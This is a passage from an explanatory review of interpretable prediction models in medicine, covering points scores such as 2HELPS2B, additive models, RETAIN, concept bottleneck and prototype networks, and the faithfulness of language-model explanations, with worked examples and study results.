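Some requirements come from institutions instead of users. According to Imrie and colleagues, the American Joint Committee on Cancer, which sets standards for describing how far cancers have spread, accepts only prediction models with explicit risk equations. This requirement constrains the model's structure, so displaying an explanation alongside the prediction can't meet it. Imrie and colleagues suggest using a complex model to discover a better equation, which would then replace the model. An explicit equation lets other researchers recalculate a prediction, but it may not be readable, since even a neural network can be written as an equation.

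In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A black box that doesn't qualify for the exemption is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

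The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption excluded software for time-critical decisions, reasoning that urgency leaves staff too little time to consider other information. A points score for cardiac arrest could therefore be readable and still not qualify, because nurses use it for urgent decisions. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but the condition about independent review is part of the law.

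The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. Such systems must be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight. As passed, the Act applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Either date falls within the working life of a system that a hospital buys now.

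Imrie and colleagues write that many healthcare systems now require a detailed understanding of how a model functions. The American and European rules are less strict. Neither set requires monotonicity, a limit on the number of terms or an inherently interpretable model, and a company could meet much of what the European rules require through good documentation. A hospital that wants its nurses to see which measurement raised a score has to require this in its purchasing contract.

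## Models for patient records: scoring systems, additive models and time series

A hospital that wants a readable model for ordinary patient records can choose from three main families. Points scores suit a clinician with a few seconds and no computer. Additive models suit a team that wants to inspect a model before anyone uses it, and attention models suit clinicians who need to know which part of a patient's history mattered to the prediction.

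### Learning a points score

Many medical scores are made by fitting a statistical model and rounding its weights to whole numbers. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) shows that this rounding can badly damage the model. Any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero, so its input drops out. In one test on records of a bank's marketing calls, every weight rounded to zero, and the model gave all customers the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Since 11.3% of them did open one, the model looked almost perfectly calibrated, although it did not distinguish between customers. Enlarging all the weights before rounding keeps the small ones, but it can push the predicted risks towards 0% and 100%.

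Their own method, RiskSLIM, searches for the whole numbers directly. It minimizes

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)) + *C*₀ × (number of inputs used)

*n* is the number of patients, and *s*ᵢ is patient *i*'s score, including a fixed starting value. *y*ᵢ is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 otherwise. The first term is large when a score strongly predicts the wrong outcome, and the second adds a small penalty *C*₀ for every input used. The developer also sets limits, for example that points must be whole numbers from −5 to 5 and that at most five inputs may have nonzero points. A score of *s* corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

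With 87 inputs and 11 possible values for each, there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try. The software divides them into regions and calculates a limit on how good any score in each region could be. It discards a region if that limit is worse than the best score found so far. If it can discard everything else, it has proved that the remaining score is the best for the training data.

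This proof helps in discussions with clinicians. If the best possible score under their conditions performs badly, the conditions are too strict and more tuning won't help. However, when Ustun and Rudin gave the software 20 minutes on each of six public datasets, it finished the proof on only two. Its scores still ranked cases best on five of the six.

### Scoring one patient with 2HELPS2B

After a brain injury, a patient can have seizures with no outward sign. Doctors can detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, but continuous monitoring is expensive and requires people trained to read the recordings. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for deciding which patients need monitoring, using 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals. The doctors wanted a short score whose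 points didn't contradict medical knowledge. They also wanted accurate risk estimates, because they would use them to choose treatments. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, has six items, and its name is a mnemonic for them.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, give the example of a patient whose arm recently twitched and whose EEG shows discharges repeating at regular intervals on one side of the brain. If nothing else is abnormal, the sum looks like this:

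| Item | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side, or independently on both | 1 | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 | 0 |
| A past seizure or a suspected recent one | 1 | 1 |
| Very brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 | 0 |
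| Total | 7 | 2 |

The printed risks match a starting value of −3, so two points give *s* = −1 and a risk of 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If the discharges came faster than two per second, the patient would have three points and a 50% risk. A doctor can work out the new risk without software, which no post hoc explanation of a network allows.

Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

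| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The average error was 4.0%, within the preset limit of 5%. The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data. These are good results for such a short score, though the score underestimated risk at every level above zero.

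They also calculated the score from the first hour of recording and used it to recommend a total monitoring time of one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for 1 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more. Under this rule, doctors would miss a seizure in the next three days in 3% to 4% of patients. The study included only patients who had already had at least 12 hours of monitoring, so the figures may differ if hospitals start screening more widely.

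Most of the information for predicting seizures comes from the EEG. In *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, the score had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for clinical factors such as age and recent seizures. A fuller combination of EEG and clinical factors reached 0.84, which was not significantly higher.

### What happened when hospitals used the score

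*Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a Duke University news release by Kingery, reports that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6% after a year at two hospitals. Both hospitals had helped to develop the score, and the release does not describe the comparison behind the 63.6% figure.

Results from Texas are more modest. In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added the score and its recommendation to EEG reports at three hospital sites. Average monitoring time fell by 22.5% among patients with two points or fewer. Patients with a score of 0 still had 16.4 hours of monitoring, down from 22.4, although the recommendation was one hour. Many of the longest recordings were of patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. Their doctors may have wanted the EEG for judging the chances of recovery,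 which the score does not predict.

The Texas team called patients with two points "low risk", although the score's table lists their risk as 27% and Struck and colleagues put them in the high-risk group. Anyone could have noticed the discrepancy, but making a score readable does not guarantee that people will read it correctly.

The team's safety result is also hard to interpret. After the change, all 18 adults who had seizures had more than two points, and none of the 101 adults without seizures did. Yet the score's table predicts about ten seizures among the 38 patients with exactly two points. This clean separation suggests that something else was involved. Perhaps some readers already knew about the seizures when they added up the points. A hospital that stops monitoring sooner will also miss any silent seizures that happen later.

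Communication between clinicians may matter as much as the score. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, a conference abstract on 235 patients, describes how the intensive care doctor and the EEG specialist discussed the score every day. Monitoring of low-risk patients became significantly shorter.

Points scores are coarse. For the patient with the twitching arm, a rhythm of 2 per second adds no points, but one of 2.5 per second raises the predicted risk from 27% to 50%. The scores also give a sign the same points whatever else is true of the patient. 2HELPS2B is easy to add up, but someone must first recognize the EEG patterns, which is hard. Short recordings are easier to obtain, and Hsiao, Chang and colleagues tested the score on 670 of them in Taiwan in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025).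 Seizures followed 12% of recordings with one point and all of those with four or more, but only five recordings scored that high.

The doctors in Massachusetts later asked for an even simpler score, with at most four inputs and at most two cut-offs for the speed of any one pattern, so that nobody had to check a long list. The best such score had an AUC of 0.801, about 0.02 below the six-item version, while the best one produced by rounding reached only 0.754. Most of the drop in AUC with rounding therefore came from the method, but a team that had tried only rounding would have blamed the doctors' conditions.

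### Additive models and the asthma curve

In a points score, the risk jumps at each cut-off. An additive model can replace the jumps with a curve for each input, and it can add a few surfaces for pairs of inputs that matter in combination:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

*p* is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value, *f*ⱼ is the curve for input *x*ⱼ, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair of inputs, which software can draw as a heat map.

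*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, trained to predict death among 14,199 pneumonia patients from 46 inputs. The software first builds the curves out of many small decision trees, adding each one to reduce the errors that remain. It repeats this on 100 random samples of the patients and averages the results, which also shows how uncertain each part of a curve is. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how well they explain the remaining errors. The final model includes ten of these pairs, so a reader can see the whole model in 56 graphs.

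The age curve, for example, is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those aged 85 or more. This difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by e⁰·⁶, or about 1.8, if we ignore the pairwise terms.

The asthma graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, the fault that Lipton used as an example. Researchers first found it in the mid-1990s, in a project to decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, when a program that learned simple rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this more aggressive treatment lowered their risk.

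The most accurate model in that project was a neural network, and the researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but rejected it because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project instead used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

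The additive model showed that their worry was justified, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference talk, nobody in the 1990s knew of those problems because the rule-learning program had found no rule about chest pain or heart disease. This is some of the best evidence that reading a model can reveal faults nobody thought to test for.

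### Editing a curve

A developer can repair the asthma graph by deleting it, which sets its contribution to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither change affects the other graphs. The developer can't use the records to estimate how high to draw it, because doctors sent home too few patients with both asthma and pneumonia to tell how many would have died. Zero is probably still too low, since Caruana and colleagues expect these patients to be at much higher risk without hospital care. The new value is a clinical judgement, and the hospital should record who made it and why.

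A curve can also look informative where there are no data. For 91% of the pneumonia patients, the records gave the heart rate as 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or staff assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The heart-rate curve was nearly flat across that range, so a doctor could easily conclude that a pulse of 118 is no more dangerous than one of 70. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing the number of patients at each value beside every curve, which would prevent this mistake.

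Curves are hardest to trust when inputs rise and fall together. Suppose that nearly all patients with fast breathing also have a fast pulse, and that the two signs together should add 20 points to a risk score. Any of these invented models would fit:

| | Fast breathing | Fast pulse | Patient with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Model 2 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Model 3 | +30 | −10 | +20 |

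The models' scores differ only for patients with one sign, who are rare in the data. A doctor who read model 3 would see that a fast pulse lowers the predicted risk and might delete that term, thinking it was another problem like the asthma one. This would make the model worse, because patients with both signs would then score 30 instead of 20.

Removing the asthma input before training may not work either. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 inputs, and their curves could absorb part of asthma's effect. Before editing the model, a developer should retrain it on different samples of patients and check whether related curves change together, much as Caraker and colleagues recommend for rankings.

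An additive model also takes time to read. A purchasing committee could go through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but a night nurse would not have time. For a single patient, software can list the largest terms without computing Shapley values, because the terms add up exactly to the model's score.

### Attention over past visits

The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which part of a patient's recent history had led to an alert. A points score or additive model can show this only if a developer has turned that history into inputs, such as the change in pulse over four hours. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that takes the sequence of hospital visits as its input. It processes them from latest to earliest, to imitate a doctor reading a file, so recent visits are likely to count for more.

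RETAIN contains two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. It works in four steps:

1. It converts each diagnosis, drug or procedure into a list of numbers and adds up the lists for each visit.
2. One recurrent network gives every visit *j* a weight αⱼ. The weights add up to 1.
3. The other gives every visit a list βⱼ, which strengthens, weakens or reverses each number in the visit's list.
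4. The model multiplies the visit's list by αⱼ and βⱼ, adds up the visits and turns the total into a risk with a final set of weights *w*.

The contribution of item *k* at visit *j* is

αⱼ × *w* · (βⱼ ⊙ *v*ₖ)

where *v*ₖ is the item's list and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. In this invented example, each list has only one number and *w* is 1:

| Visit | α | β | Diagnosis | *v* | Contribution |
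|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 0.1 | 0.5 | High blood pressure | 2 | 0.10 |
| Six months ago | 0.3 | 0.8 | Palpitations | 3 | 0.72 |
| Last week | 0.6 | 0.9 | Breathlessness | 4 | 2.16 |
| Last week | 0.6 | 0.9 | Skin rash | −0.5 | −0.27 |

The contributions add up to 2.71. With a starting value of −3, the total is −0.29 and the risk is 43%. A doctor can see that last week's breathlessness mattered most, which answers the question the Toronto clinicians asked.

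Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients and found it about as accurate as ordinary recurrent networks. They also describe it as about as easy to interpret as traditional models. This is true of the final sum, but the values of α and β come from two neural networks that people can't interpret.

This matters when someone asks what would have happened without a diagnosis. The palpitations' contribution of 0.72 is correct for the original calculation, but it poorly predicts how much the total would fall without them, because RETAIN would recalculate the weights. If the three visits now had weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and β stayed the same, the total would fall by only about 0.3.

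Researchers on language models have argued about a similar problem. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction, and concluded that the weights do not explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, and that changing the weights after training is weak evidence about the model that learned them. Jain and Wallace's objection applies less to RETAIN's contributions than to raw attention weights, because the contributions also include β and the final weights and can be negative. But a doctor who wants to know what would change the predicted risk still needs the software to remove the diagnosis and run the model again.

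Kwon and colleagues developed RetainVis with medical experts in 2018. It uses a version of RETAIN that includes the time between visits, and it lets users edit a patient's history on the screen and see the new prediction. Like the five-second risk graph in Trondheim, it gives clinicians something to investigate instead of a finished list of reasons. Attention models still need long histories, which patients on a first visit don't have.

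### How accurate the three families are

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with two kinds of black box made from many decision trees. The table gives the AUC:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
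| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

These results are from 2015, but the newer insurance study by Laub and colleagues also found that an additive model performed as well as a neural network. Points scores seem to lose a little more accuracy, as they did in the study of falls at Johns Hopkins. It is less clear whether interpretable models can match the accuracy of other models on long patient histories, because RETAIN was compared with the recurrent networks of 2016, and sequence models have improved greatly since then.

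### Whether simple models deserve their appeal

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, warns that the intuitive appeal of readable models is not enough to justify using them in medicine. He doubts that regression or decision trees can replace deep networks where the networks perform extremely well. He also cites the apartment experiments as evidence that people overlook errors even in simple models. If so, hospital staff may feel safer with a points score than they should, as the relabelled risk groups in Texas suggest.

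Grote considers readable models the most promising answer to black boxes, especially networks with some readable parts. RETAIN fits that description. A network that does well in one hospital may fail in the next because the cameras or patients differ, so he prefers a model whose behaviour is stable and well understood. He admits that this preference is partly a value judgement, and that new networks could overturn the claim that readable models are accurate enough.

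2HELPS2B lost little accuracy at new hospitals, which supports his preference for stability. But a trained person had already described each EEG in a few standard terms and could allow for a poor recording. The comparison is therefore between a neural network and a score plus an expert, who accounts for most of the score's cost.

Whether people overlook errors in a readable model may depend on the situation in which they read it. In the apartment experiments, laypeople made one estimate after another. Researchers found the asthma problem while examining a model before anyone used it, when they had time to ask why a result looked strange. A readable model may do little to help a nurse catch a wrong alert at night but still help a review team find a fault that affects thousands of patients.

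That reply depends on a few successful cases, and nobody reports the faults that reviewers missed. A hospital could test it with little effort by planting several false curves in an additive model, some as obvious as the asthma graph and some hidden among correlated inputs, and counting how many its reviewers find.

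## Models for images and text: concepts, reference cases and language models

The readable models for patient records rely on inputs that already have names. A points score can add a point for a past seizure because someone has recorded it. An X-ray, however, reaches the software as a grid of brightness values, and a radiologist can't interpret a single value because the medical meaning lies in patterns of many pixels, such as the edge of a bone. Single words can be nearly as uninformative. If a note reads "no fever since Tuesday" and an explanation gives "fever" +5 points, the doctor can't tell whether the model took account of the "no".

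Adding up the attributions over a region at least shows where the model found its evidence. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) point out in *IAIA-BL*, a paper on mammograms, that highlighting a vase is a good way to explain why a picture counts as containing a vase, but doesn't explain why the vase is Roman rather than Asian. Similarly, a radiologist who has already found a breast lump wants to know what makes it look malignant, and highlighting the lump doesn't explain that.

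*A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) lists five things people want from interpretability in this field: a location, a visual pattern they recognize, a link to a physical property such as size or density, a transparent model, and something they can act on. A heat map mainly gives the location. To provide more, developers have built models that name their findings, compare the image with stored cases, or write out reasons.

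### Findings first, then the diagnosis

In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns the image *x* into scores for a short list of named concepts, *g*(*x*). A second, usually much smaller model *f* computes the prediction, *f*(*g*(*x*)), from those scores alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The task was to grade osteoarthritis, a disease of worn joints, on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had already labelled ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. Here is how a correction works, with invented numbers and a simpler second stage than the small network Koh and colleagues used:

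grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

1. The first network scores narrowing as 2 and spurs as 2.
2. The second stage calculates a grade of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.2.
3. A radiologist agrees about the narrowing but recognizes the "spur" as a flaw in the image, and changes that score to 0.
4. The software recalculates the grade as 1.4.

The radiologist has learned how much the spur affected the grade, and the new grade reflects what the radiologist knows. This helps clinicians check the model against their judgment. Like a counterfactual explanation, though, the new grade describes only the model and does not predict what would happen if a surgeon removed a spur.

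The best bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network on knees, with a typical error of 0.418 grades compared with 0.441, but they were less accurate on the harder task of telling 200 bird species apart. Correcting two findings per knee reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Those corrections, though, came from software that copied the right values from the dataset, not from a radiologist. Radiologists also assign the grade partly from these same findings, so correcting the findings does much to correct the predicted grade. Corrections would probably help less if the model had to predict which patients will need a knee replacement, since that depends on much that an X-ray doesn't show.

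The training method matters too. A developer can train the two stages separately, or train them together by minimizing

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the concepts

When Koh and colleagues set λ very low, the concept scores matched the radiologists' labels less closely, and replacing the scores with the correct values made the grades slightly less accurate.

### Whether people make useful corrections

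Most later medical tests have also simulated the clinician. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers corrected 18 of a dermatology model's concepts, which raised its accuracy by 8.8 percentage points to 82.8%. Wrong corrections made the model worse, so the benefit depends on whether the person recognizes the findings better than the model does.

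In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had real people make the corrections. The 705 lay participants either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for an email or "striped chest" for a bird, and correctly classified eight of the ten items each person saw.

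| Help from the model | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not significant. But seeing the model's concepts may have reduced over-reliance on it for emails. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction. There was no clear benefit of this kind for the sparrows.

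About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. On the sparrows, the rest reached 86%, significantly more than people who saw only the prediction, but people who make corrections may be more careful in general. Even on the sparrows, participants changed only 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that the design helps most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people use the controls. Grading a knee might meet the first two conditions. They also point out that Furby and colleagues' earlier study with dermatology experts had no group without AI and no group that saw only the prediction, so it can't show what the concepts or the corrections contributed. A hospital that wants radiologists to correct findings still has to test whether they do so and have the time.

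### Leakage

The correction in the knee example works only if the spur score describes spurs and nothing else. Concept leakage violates this condition. Training often encourages leakage because extra information hidden in the score's decimal places can make the diagnosis more accurate.

Suppose a model scores spurs as 0.9 in patients who have spurs and severe arthritis, and as 0.6 in patients who have spurs and mild arthritis. Its second stage predicts severe arthritis for any score above 0.75. When a radiologist correctly confirms a spur in a mild case, the software raises the score from 0.6 to 1. The model's prediction, which had been correct, changes to severe arthritis.

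*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy. If the best possible predictor could reach 80% from the true concepts, and a model reaches 86% from its own concept scores, then at least six points must come from other information in those scores. A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that recognizes the concepts badly could leak and still stay under 80%.

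*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a test for leakage that scrambles the concept information to make it meaningless. A model that really relies on the concepts should then be right 10% of the time, because there are ten kinds of image to choose from. The paper's own model, which learns how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage. A model whose concept scores came from image-and-text software instead of human labels leaked strongly.

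Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Yes/no concepts.** *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that rounds every score to yes or no before the second stage. Both patients in the example would then get a 1, and the hidden information would disappear. So would the difference between an obvious spur and a doubtful one.
- **A limit on information.** *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the concept scores for carrying information about the image beyond what the prediction needs. This greatly reduced leakage and also improved accuracy, but the tests used birds, other animals and everyday objects.
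- **Fixed connections.** *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may influence each other and the prediction, which removes some routes for irrelevant information.
- **Extra scores without names.** *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports the theory that a short list of concepts has too little room for what the image contains, so the surplus ends up in the named scores. Adding unnamed scores gives it somewhere else to go.

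The last remedy moves the extra information instead of removing it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this is often the right aim, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model limited to an incomplete list can't be accurate. In a test with 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 48% of birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed scores identified 73%, recognized the named concepts about equally well, and still improved when the software corrected those concepts.

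That model needed special training to respond properly to corrections. This training replaces all the concept scores with the correct values and penalizes any error that remains in the final prediction. The second stage then learns to use the corrected values, and the unnamed scores come to supply only information that the concepts lack.

Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a hospital with an incomplete list of concepts has to give up either accuracy or a full explanation. But the extra 25 points come from information that clinicians can't inspect, which could be the make of the scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a worry but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general. A hospital can't set them aside, because finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to want named concepts. A developer who kept the unnamed part separate, as Barbiero and colleagues did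 with the residual in their language models, could switch it off and report how often the diagnosis changes.

The result also undermines the dermatology paper's claim that its model's response to corrections proves the diagnosis does not bypass the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky models also responded to corrections, so a response shows that the concepts affect a model's output but does not rule out other influences.

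### The cost of labels

Labelling ten findings on each of 36,369 X-rays would take a radiologist about 500 hours, at five seconds for each of the 363,690 labels. Koh and colleagues could use labels that already existed. They also found that the labelling could be reduced, because one of their bottleneck models needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match an ordinary network trained on all of them.

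*Beyond Explanation* (2026) takes labels from radiologists' existing work. For chest X-rays, its software searched the reports for ten findings and used rules to recognize negations such as "no effusion". The researchers then checked the model's predictions against the reports. This check can reveal a sentence that the software misread, but not a finding that the radiologist never mentioned. For a separate group of patients, specialists judged the predictions and the effects of changing concepts.

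Another shortcut is to label every case of a disease with all its typical signs. Bogani and colleagues describe this problem in a popular bird dataset, where a bird photographed from behind can be labeled "striped breast". A knee model trained on such labels would learn to report spurs in every severe case, including those without any, and a radiologist would have to keep correcting it.

### Comparing a scan with stored cases

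A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with stored reference examples, called prototypes. Barnett and colleagues built one for breast lumps. It first scores the lump's edge, or margin, for each of three types: sharply defined, blurred and spiculated (with thin spikes pointing outwards, which suggest cancer). It then estimates the risk of malignancy from those three scores alone.

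1. The network converts the image into a grid of 14 × 14 positions and describes each position with 512 numbers.
2. Each of its 11 prototypes is also a list of 512 numbers, matched to a patch of a training image, so the software can display that patch.
3. The software calculates the squared distance *d* between each position and each prototype, and turns it into a similarity of log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 3 gives about 0.3.
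4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
5. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each margin type, and a second weighted sum gives the risk.

The radiologist sees the lump, the stored patches (prototypes) it most resembles, and how much each contributed. The prototypes belong to named margin types, so the display partly answers the question about the vase by marking an area and also identifying its margin as spiculated.

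An earlier version of the model was accurate but relied on parts of the image that had nothing to do with the margin. A radiologist then marked the important part of the margin on 30 images, and the researchers added a penalty for prototypes that responded to other parts of the image. For other training images, the penalty used only the outline of the lump. The researchers also removed four of the original 15 prototypes.

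| | Barnett's model | Original prototype network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Strongest responses that fall on the lump | 94% | 51% | 45% to 53% |
| Strongest responses that fall on the marked part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% to 24% |

The figures for the ordinary network's responses come from two post hoc heat-map methods. Marking thirty images is little work for this improvement, and far less than labelling ten findings on every scan.

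For malignancy, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information but worked on ordinary monitors. The test included only 75 lumps, so these differences are uncertain. The researchers also excluded 620 of the 1,136 lumps, mostly because surrounding tissue hid the margin, and a hospital would still need a way to handle such cases.

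Barnett and colleagues report closer agreement on margins between the model and their radiologist than other studies found between radiologists. The comparison favours the model because the same radiologist labelled both the training and test images, so the model may have learned that person's habits.

### Whether the similarities match a radiologist's

Barnett and colleagues used the marked images to train the model on which regions to use. The markings don't show that two patches the model scores as similar would look similar to a radiologist, and the team left tests with readers to future work.

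Other evidence gives reason for doubt. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) used image compression and specially designed noise to show that the original prototype network's measure of similarity can differ from human judgment. Anyone can see that a bird's wing does not match a bird's foot, but the paper warns that bad matches are harder to notice in medical images, where the user may be hoping to learn from the network. For *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matching patches from non-medical images. All but one of the newer methods produced less convincing matches than the original network.

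In the doctoral thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist judged 20 of 30 matched mammogram patches to be clinically similar to their prototypes, and found the explanations of benign predictions satisfying in half of the cases. With so few patches, the true rate of similarity could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%, and another radiologist might have judged differently.

Such tests are rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging, chosen mainly because they introduced new methods. Only 26 offered explanations based on image parts or whole cases. Four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful, and only two studies tested explanations with people. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) found that earlier mammography papers had judged their prototypes from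 selected examples. It proposed systematic measures based on medical knowledge.

Faithfulness is a concern even though the network calculates with its prototypes. Each position in the grid can draw on a wide area of the image, so the displayed patch's score may come from pixels outside it. A developer can check this by covering the patch to see whether the similarity disappears, then covering everything except the patch to see whether it remains.

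Prototype networks suit clinicians who want to compare a difficult image with earlier ones and have time to do so. The Toronto clinicians rejected similar patients as explanations for urgent work, and prototype networks do not make the comparison quicker. The networks also do not show what the two matched patches have in common. A radiologist may assume that it is the spikes when the network has matched the brightness of the tissue.

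### Three kinds of text from a language model

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which clinicians find easy to read. But these reasons may be generated in quite different ways, and what a clinician can learn from them depends on how they were generated.

| Text | What a clinician can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale written after the answer | Whether the reasons are medically sound | Whether they played any part in the answer |
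| Reasoning written before the answer | Whether the findings it mentions fit the patient | What else influenced the answer |
| Cited source | Whether the source exists, supports the advice and applies to this patient | Whether the model relied on it |

The written reasons that did well in Hou and Wang's survey belong in the first row.

A language model generates each word from the text so far, so reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer, but whether it does has to be tested. *NeRD* (2026) describes a model that lists the findings in an image of a skin lesion and then gives a diagnosis. The researchers took 73 cases in which the diagnosis and at least one finding were wrong, replaced the wrong findings in the text with the dataset's labels, and had the model diagnose the lesions again. They changed an average of 2.26 findings per case, and accuracy on the whole test set rose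 from 80.76% to 85.82%.

Those percentages match 319 and 339 correct diagnoses out of 395, so the corrections fixed the diagnosis in about 20 of the 73 cases, which shows that the text had some influence. In the rest, the diagnosis stayed wrong, either because the findings were not enough to determine it or because the model gave more weight to something else. The gain also overstates the benefit in practice, because the researchers chose only cases with a wrong diagnosis, so accuracy could not fall. A dermatologist wouldn't know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, and would sometimes "correct" a case that was already right.

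A stricter test would be to insert false findings into the text of correctly diagnosed cases. If the text determines the answer, many diagnoses should change. Barbiero and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's written reasoning was only weakly linked to its answers, which suggests that some medical models would fail this test.

A hospital can change patients' records to look for influences that a model's displayed reasoning leaves out, which editing the reasoning cannot reveal. For example, it could add the line "the family doctor suspects gout" to 100 records. Suppose the diagnosis changes to gout in 30 of them, but the reasoning mentions the family doctor in only 12 of those 30. The reasoning then omits what changed the answer in the other 18. This test needs no access to the model's internal numbers, and clinicians could choose which lines to add, such as a patient's insurance status or a colleague's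 mistaken opinion.

Cited sources are the most useful of the three for clinicians who have to justify a decision, because a colleague can check a guideline without trusting the model. But the model may cite a guideline it did not need for its advice. The developer can test for this by removing the guideline from the material the model searches, or changing the recommended dose in it, and checking whether the advice stays the same.

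Clinicians asked to know how certain the model's output is, and none of these texts alone shows that. A model can produce a fluent paragraph even when its answer is a guess, and displaying its reasoning may make clinicians more inclined to defer to it.

### Looking for concepts inside a finished model

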